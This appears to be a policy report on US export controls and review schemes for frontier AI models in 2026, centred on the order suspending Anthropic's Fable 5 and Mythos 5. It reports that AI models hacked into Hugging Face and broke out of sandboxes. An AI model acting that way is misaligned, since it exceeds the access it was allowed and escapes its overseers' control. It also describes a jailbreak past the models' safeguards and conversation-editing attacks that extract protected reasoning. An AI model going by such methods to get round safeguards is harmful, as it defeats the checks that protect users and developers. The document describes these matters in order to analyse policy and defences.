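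Other critics expect companies to have little real choice about taking part. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can decline to join the program, but the NSA can still designate their models without their consent. The order attaches no duties to this designation, but customers or other agencies could still treat a covered model that hasn't been reviewed as unsafe. Ropes & Gray expects similar pressure on companies, since voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard for everyone.

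Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of the order's rejection of licensing but warned that secret benchmarks and federal decisions could still favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

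These warnings are plausible because disputes before the order gave developers good reason to accept a voluntary request. The White House had opposed the wider release of Mythos before any formal review system existed. Earlier in 2026, the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

But they also show that the pressure did not depend on the order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) defended the May draft partly on the grounds that, without a settled process, the government would still get access to models through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". The signed order improves on such private arrangements by giving companies a published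 procedure and a 30-day limit on the government's exclusive access, although the secret benchmark makes the central decision hard to challenge.

After the export order against Anthropic, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the framework had become part of a de facto licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only. In that case, the government used export law to compel Anthropic. A company can legally refuse the review, but it has to consider what the government might do to it under other laws.

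## The US export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, June 2026

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order setting up voluntary reviews. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help someone attack a computer. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

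Before Fable's launch, US officials, the British AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

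Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about this, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all companies' frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

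Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who says the government wrote the export letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the models. A defence of the order in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

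The is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

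### Why Americans lost access too

The letter restricted people by nationality, wherever they were. Under the EAR, a foreign person is generally anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If Anthropic had only blocked connections from abroad, a French engineer on a work visa in Seattle could still have used Fable, which would have breached the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers that evening and kept its older models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

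With more time, Anthropic could have checked its customers' documents, but many people use a model without having an account. Businesses build models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, and some of these systems switch to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee or contractor could use a restricted model through such a system. To obey the order while keeping Fable online, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to know the nationality of everyone whose requests reached Fable.

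### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Officials feared that people who got past Fable's safeguards could use it to find and exploit software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public statement of this concern, by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks wrote that the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

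Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, of a kind that Fable's safeguards normally blocked as a precaution. It tested eight other models on the most serious item in the Amazon report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and all eight could produce it. They included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order to Anthropic did not cover. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no frontier developer could release a model.

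Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its models back. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June supporting its position. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

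Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had made the evaluation, he pointed to the same centre, according to S&P Global (2026). The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because safeguards can be very strong and still not strong enough for a particular model, but they leave it unclear what evidence the order was based on.

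A better argument for caution than the flaws in the Amazon report is that Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, and Anthropic itself thought Mythos too dangerous to sell to the public. Anthropic also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. An official who believed the Amazon finding was a step towards one had reason to worry, even if the finding itself was minor. No tester had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

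### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. The letter ended the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Because the government approved whole organisations, Anthropic no longer had to check each user's nationality.

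The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos, the less protected product, came back first because the government could choose who received it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covers deemed exports, so foreign nationals inside the United States could use the models again. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

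| Period in 2026 | Licence requirement | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | None | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Both models, all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Both models, with exemptions for Mythos 5 | No customers | Organisations on the government's list |
| From 1 July | None | General public | A set of US organisations |

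The government withdrew the licence requirement completely, so S&P Global's description of the outcome as a partial reversal is true only of access to Mythos 5. On 1 July, only the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June had regained access to the model, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. A British partner, for example, no longer needed to be covered by a US licence but still had to wait for Anthropic to provide the model. Anthropic had chosen to limit access to Mythos 5 before the export order, and it now consulted the government about whom to add.

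### What Anthropic promised

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that the letter does not set criteria for reimposing the requirement or give Anthropic a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

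Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. When it blocks a request, Fable users get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, working alongside Anthropic's engineers. The company will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the 2 June order created. It will also set up joint research teams, provide computing power for the government's tests, and work with other developers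 on a shared voluntary standard.

Much of this resembles the voluntary review in the 2 June order, and Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. But unlike other developers, which can decline the review without breaking any promise, Anthropic risks a new licence requirement if Commerce decides that it has not cooperated enough.

In response to the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, since developers and governments had not agreed on one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would have scored very low for added ability. A government that disagreed would have to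 say which score it disputed.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

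Four members of the House, from both parties, questioned that ground on 18 June. They asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public before identifying the models as an emerging technology. They read the next paragraph of the act as requiring both steps. Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His answer does not address a requirement in the section on emerging technologies, though it may be right for is-informed letters in general.

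Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the more familiar kind of power, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will get it. But Lutnick's order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the military-intelligence risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that an order limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account in Canada. But nationality is a poor guide to who is working for a foreign military, since the same officer could pay an American to open an account, and the order did not apply to Americans.

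The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relays a report that would fit the military-intelligence ground better than the Amazon finding does. Neither provision would be enough by itself, because export law must also cover the model, and using the model must count as exporting it. Commerce had not taken either position before.

### A model as controlled technology

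Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as things it might control. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter was the first time it had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Under the legal definition, technology must be needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter does not identify any such item for Fable or Mythos. The word "models" in that definition dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI.

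Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a way around this. If Fable tells someone how to build cyberattack software that export law covers, the answer itself might count as technology. The theory is plausible for a few dangerous answers, but it does not obviously justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable to draft a contract. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

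The theory also does not match what Lutnick wrote. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the licence requirement named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Under the theory, Commerce would also have been controlling answers the models had not yet given.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software, because Fable was so widely available. This is wrong about the weights, which Anthropic never published. But if giving a customer access to Fable counts as releasing the model, then Anthropic had already released it to the general public three days before the order, and Commerce would have to explain why that was a release but not a publication. This would be easier for Mythos 5, which only selected partners had received.

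Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could publish a control under classification 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List. Every developer would then know which technical capabilities concerned the government.

### Remote use as an export

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model runs on a remote server and the customer receives only the answer, not the weights or source code. BIS advised in three opinions on cloud computing, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. Companies relied on these opinions widely, and BIS still had them on its website after the June letter, according to Mayer Brown.

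BIS can change its advice, but it did so in a private letter to one company, which left other cloud providers unsure whether the opinions still protected them. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked that authority.

For people inside the United States, the argument depends on what counts as a "release" under the deemed-export rule. BIS said in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating a model's reply as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

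Commerce's best counterargument may be distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the model's ability without the weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with a comparison to compiled object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original source code.

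The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad may still count as exporting software. Distillation is also a weak reason for so broad an order, because it takes vast numbers of questions. Anthropic could limit or investigate heavy use without cutting off a lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of them work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both argue that giving a foreign person access to weights probably releases technology. Covering these employees was also one of the least sensible parts of the order because, as Rozenshtein noted, Commerce might have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted these employees for Mythos 5.

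The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Treasury's sanctions powers would be an even shakier legal basis, though the department already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the existing emergency order on information technology deals with imports from foreign adversaries. The government would have needed a new legal theory whichever department had acted.

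### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Courts had one opportunity to examine these questions, when Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company, based in San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary ruling to stop enforcement.

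MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was central to building and running its product. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable's answers were informational materials. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company could not catch up once its competitors had moved ahead. The claim about competitors is hard to accept in full, since the shutdown also affected any of them that used Fable. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried that the government could later do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

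Anthropic did not join the suit, and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The court therefore never decided whether Commerce can treat remote use as an export. Spencer Fane, the firm that called the settlement a ceasefire, represented Legion, so the firm's commentary is not neutral.

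### Was the order justified?

Supporters of the order can point to its speed. An ordinary rule requires public notice and time for comments. Fable was already in use around the world, and Anthropic had refused to pause it. If the danger was as serious as Sacks believed, the government could not wait months. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

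This is a reasonable defence of acting on 12 June, if officials honestly believed the Amazon finding was serious. It does less to justify the order's worldwide scope, and very little to justify 18 days without a published standard. The House members asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, who would decide, and whether models with similar abilities would face the same test. The government could have answered these questions without revealing how the bypass worked.

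Secrecy made more sense in the cases for which BIS had developed these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS's letters to chip companies concerned sales to particular customers in China. Those letters affected a seller and a few buyers, whereas the Anthropic letter affected people and businesses everywhere, who learned about it from the company's website.

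The lack of a standard also encouraged suspicion that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a valid national security framework would apply consistently across the industry. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, but this evidence is circumstantial. In June the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the first release of GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company. But that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic had already launched its models when it received an order backed by criminal penalties.

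The worldwide ban also took a defensive tool away from users in allied countries, even if it was the only quick way to stop hostile users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that models like Mythos can help cyber defenders worldwide and that regulators need to know what such models can do. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, relays the complaint that the government was keeping the models from Canadians while loopholes allowed the chips used to make such models to go to China.

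Critics also expected China's AI companies to benefit. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, thought customers would now see a risk of losing access to models from OpenAI and Google as well. A business that runs a downloaded Chinese open-weight model on its own computers does not face that risk.

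William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that earlier strict US controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He does not think selling freely is the answer, because some exports always end up in China and Russia, and he doubts that technical safeguards can be a permanent fix. Of the remaining options, he prefers that American companies innovate faster.

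The warnings about lost customers were predictions, most of them from the first week of the shutdown. Eighteen days is probably too short for a large company to replace its AI supplier, but long enough for its managers to start paying for a backup. They have reason to keep the backup because the government could restrict a model again. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order.

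## US controls after the Anthropic order, to December 2026

### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

While Fable and Mythos were still offline, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

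Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the request on 24 June, as The Information first reported. In a memo, he wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. Lutnick had signed the export order against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier.

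The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But according to Altman's memo, officials could reject a customer.

OpenAI gave two kinds of reason for going along with this, one tactical and one about the model. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the limited preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while the company helped the administration develop the review framework that the 2 June executive order required. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. It found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium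 and Firefox browsers, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming permanent. Altman wrote in his memo that it was "not our preferred long term model", and the company argued in its announcement that a government access process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including computer network defenders. OpenAI could object and still comply because it expected the delay to be short.

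OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. No law required the clearance, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The delay also disrupted customers less than Anthropic's 18-day shutdown, because nobody lost a model they had already built into their work.

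### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review, and a White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials went through the final design with invited companies on 4 August. The White House decided not to publish it.

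Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days with a model, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, so no single agency is in charge.

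Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more relevant, since a developer may change a model's behaviour and safeguards a great deal in the last weeks before release. It also means that a company will learn of a serious problem after it has planned a launch, when it has the most to lose by postponing.

The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open-weight models. The June order did not distinguish between open and closed models. An American company about to publish the weights of a powerful model now has no place in the process, although its release, unlike that of a closed model, could not be reversed. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. That wording leaves room for a review before release, and administration officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering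 one, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

An extension would still do little about Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never suited to advanced Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American developers join a voluntary scheme partly to stay on good terms with Washington, but Moonshot has no such reason to join.

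Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling", and told Fortune (2026) that the government could not regulate such important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. The officials told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

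There is a fair case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. The order classifies the testing process for such reasons, but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, access and the choice of early partners. The official who spoke to Axios gave no security reason for withholding the framework, saying only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

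The public also lost a source of information about the tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers that are separate from the framework. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older deals. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Administration officials later told the centre to stop publishing reports on its reviews while agencies put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

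### How later models were reviewed

No official list of participants exists. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished and that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Accounts of later releases therefore rely on what companies chose to disclose and what officials told reporters.

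| Model | Release in 2026 | What is public about government testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Preview 26 June, general release 9 July | US officials saw its capabilities before the preview and asked for limits |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | US testers had access; the British AI Security Institute did not |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September, in stages | OpenAI submitted it for US review; the British institute also tested it |
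| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | The White House reportedly asked for US tests before British ones |
| Gemini 4 | Autumn | No confirmed review under the framework |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | The British institute tested the underlying model; no confirmed US review |

OpenAI has been the most open about taking part. Altman said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Astra was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI believed it had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them without human help. The company paused some internal work in August to add stricter safeguards. It then gave the model first to business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved testers, and planned a version with extra cyber safeguards for paying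 ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. It is not public how much of this staging came from OpenAI's own policy and how much from the government's review.

A nationality limit can remain in place after the legal order behind it is withdrawn. The Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement on Anthropic's earlier Mythos model on 30 June, but two months later Anthropic offered its new model, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of US organisations. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The British AI Security Institute, which had tested every earlier Anthropic model before release, was among those left out.

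Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official confirmed the practice and said it "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The official said the reason was that the United States wanted time to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico.

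That reason would justify a short head start, but it is a less convincing reason to exclude one of the world's best-resourced government testing bodies, whose findings could also help Washington. The British institute tested Astra before its release, so the policy may have been about who tested first. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

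By November the institute was testing again. It evaluated the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did two other outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had promised the US government early access to models like these in June, so a US review is likely, but neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed one. Fable 5.2 went to all users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical work can apply through the company's verification programmes. This is closer to the system OpenAI had asked for, in which the developer vets its customers under standing rules.

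Even less is known about whether the government reviewed Gemini 4. Google commented on the draft framework and has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre, but neither fact shows that a review took place.

### The September accord

A second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is public. President Trump and technology executives signed it in late September, and it covers how companies supervise their own models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to get into off-limits computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

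The concern about models breaking into systems was recent. In July, OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. An export licence would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the developers were running the models themselves.

Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so two companies could comply and still be hard to compare. It also does not specify who may use a model. The government still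 decides that through the unpublished framework and private requests.

### The Remote Access Security Act

If a company refused a request, Commerce could send it a letter like those it sent Anthropic in June, but would face the same doubt about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt by adding remote access to the activities Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could then require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item through a network, even if the item never moves.

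The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Congress had not completed it by mid-November.

An unfinished bill has no legal force, but it affects arguments about the present law. A company fighting a new order could ask why BIS pressed Congress for a power it already claims to have. The government could answer that legislatures often pass laws to confirm or clarify a power, and American courts are generally wary of reading much into a bill that Congress has not enacted. BIS's own advice that remote use is not an export probably damages the government's case more.

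Supporters of the bill mainly want to close a gap in the chip controls, which allow a Chinese company that may not buy an advanced American chip to rent time on one in another country. The case against the bill is that it is too broad. Cloud computing companies serve huge numbers of foreign customers, and a general power over remote access could in time extend to ordinary software. A foreign business choosing a supplier would have to consider how Commerce might later use that power, the same worry that the Anthropic shutdown created.

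The bill would also settle only half of the June dispute, the question of whether Commerce can control remote use. Commerce would still have to show that a finished model is an item that export law covers.

### The November rule on rented chips

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, BIS issued an interim final rule aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in data centres outside China. It took effect three days later. Earlier controls had concentrated on where the chips went, so a company in Shanghai could not import them but could connect to a data centre in, say, Malaysia and train a model there. The new rule makes that kind of remote use subject to licensing.

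The rule tightens BIS's control over computing hardware but does not restrict AI models themselves. It targets companies that rent computing power to train or run their own models, not Chinese businesses that use an American model through an API. In the same document, BIS deleted its only listed control on models, an unenforced entry for model weights.

This gives the bureau a somewhat stronger legal case than it had in June. An advanced chip is a physical item plainly on the control list, and somebody has to ship it to the foreign data centre, so BIS can attach conditions to that export. Fable's customers received no item. A cloud company could still challenge the rule by quoting the bureau's old advice and the pending bill, much as Anthropic's defenders did.

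The rule could either reduce or increase the number of strong open-weight models released. With less computing power, Chinese developers will find it harder to train models near the frontier, so they may have fewer strong ones to publish. But they already published weights partly because they lacked the chips to serve foreign customers, and the rule gives them more reason to do so.

### Restrictions on distillation

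Chip controls also do not stop a rival from learning from an American model's answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic argue that Chinese competitors use distillation to reproduce advanced abilities sooner and more cheaply. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US government later accused Moonshot of drawing on the capabilities of an Anthropic model for Kimi K3, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports.

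Distillers want a model's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answers. Modern models write out this reasoning as they break a problem into parts, try tools and correct their mistakes. A rival model trained on it can learn both the answer and how to reach it. Anthropic therefore concentrates on protecting Claude's reasoning, which it does in three ways.

Anthropic limits what customers can do with Claude's reasoning after Claude has produced it. Distillers had been editing the earlier part of a conversation to trick Claude into revealing its protected reasoning. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic stopped API accounts created since 31 August from changing certain parts of the earlier conversation, and in November it extended the restriction to all API accounts. Anthropic also prevents older Claude models, which have weaker protections, from reading newer models' reasoning.

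Anthropic also trained two classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the full reasoning, directly or indirectly. It says they block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. To make repeated attempts expensive, it has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. Customers whose harmless requests are blocked may also have to pay.

The last measure is to look for patterns across accounts. One distiller may run thousands of accounts that each seem ordinary but share payment methods and send similarly worded requests at a similar pace. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of such accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. It says it has turned down revenue from trillions of tokens of paid use as a result.

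Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that these methods had cut the reasoning data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. However, Anthropic can count only what leaves its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other American providers, and they still have whatever they collected earlier.

Anthropic accused Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, of trying to distil Claude while developing its model GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It is unclear from the accusation how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from Claude. It is also unclear from Anthropic's figures whether the new defences have slowed Z.ai or Moonshot, since both companies also have their own researchers, data and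 training methods. If their next models fall further behind the American ones, that would be better evidence that the defences slowed them, but the November chip rule could also explain the wider gap.

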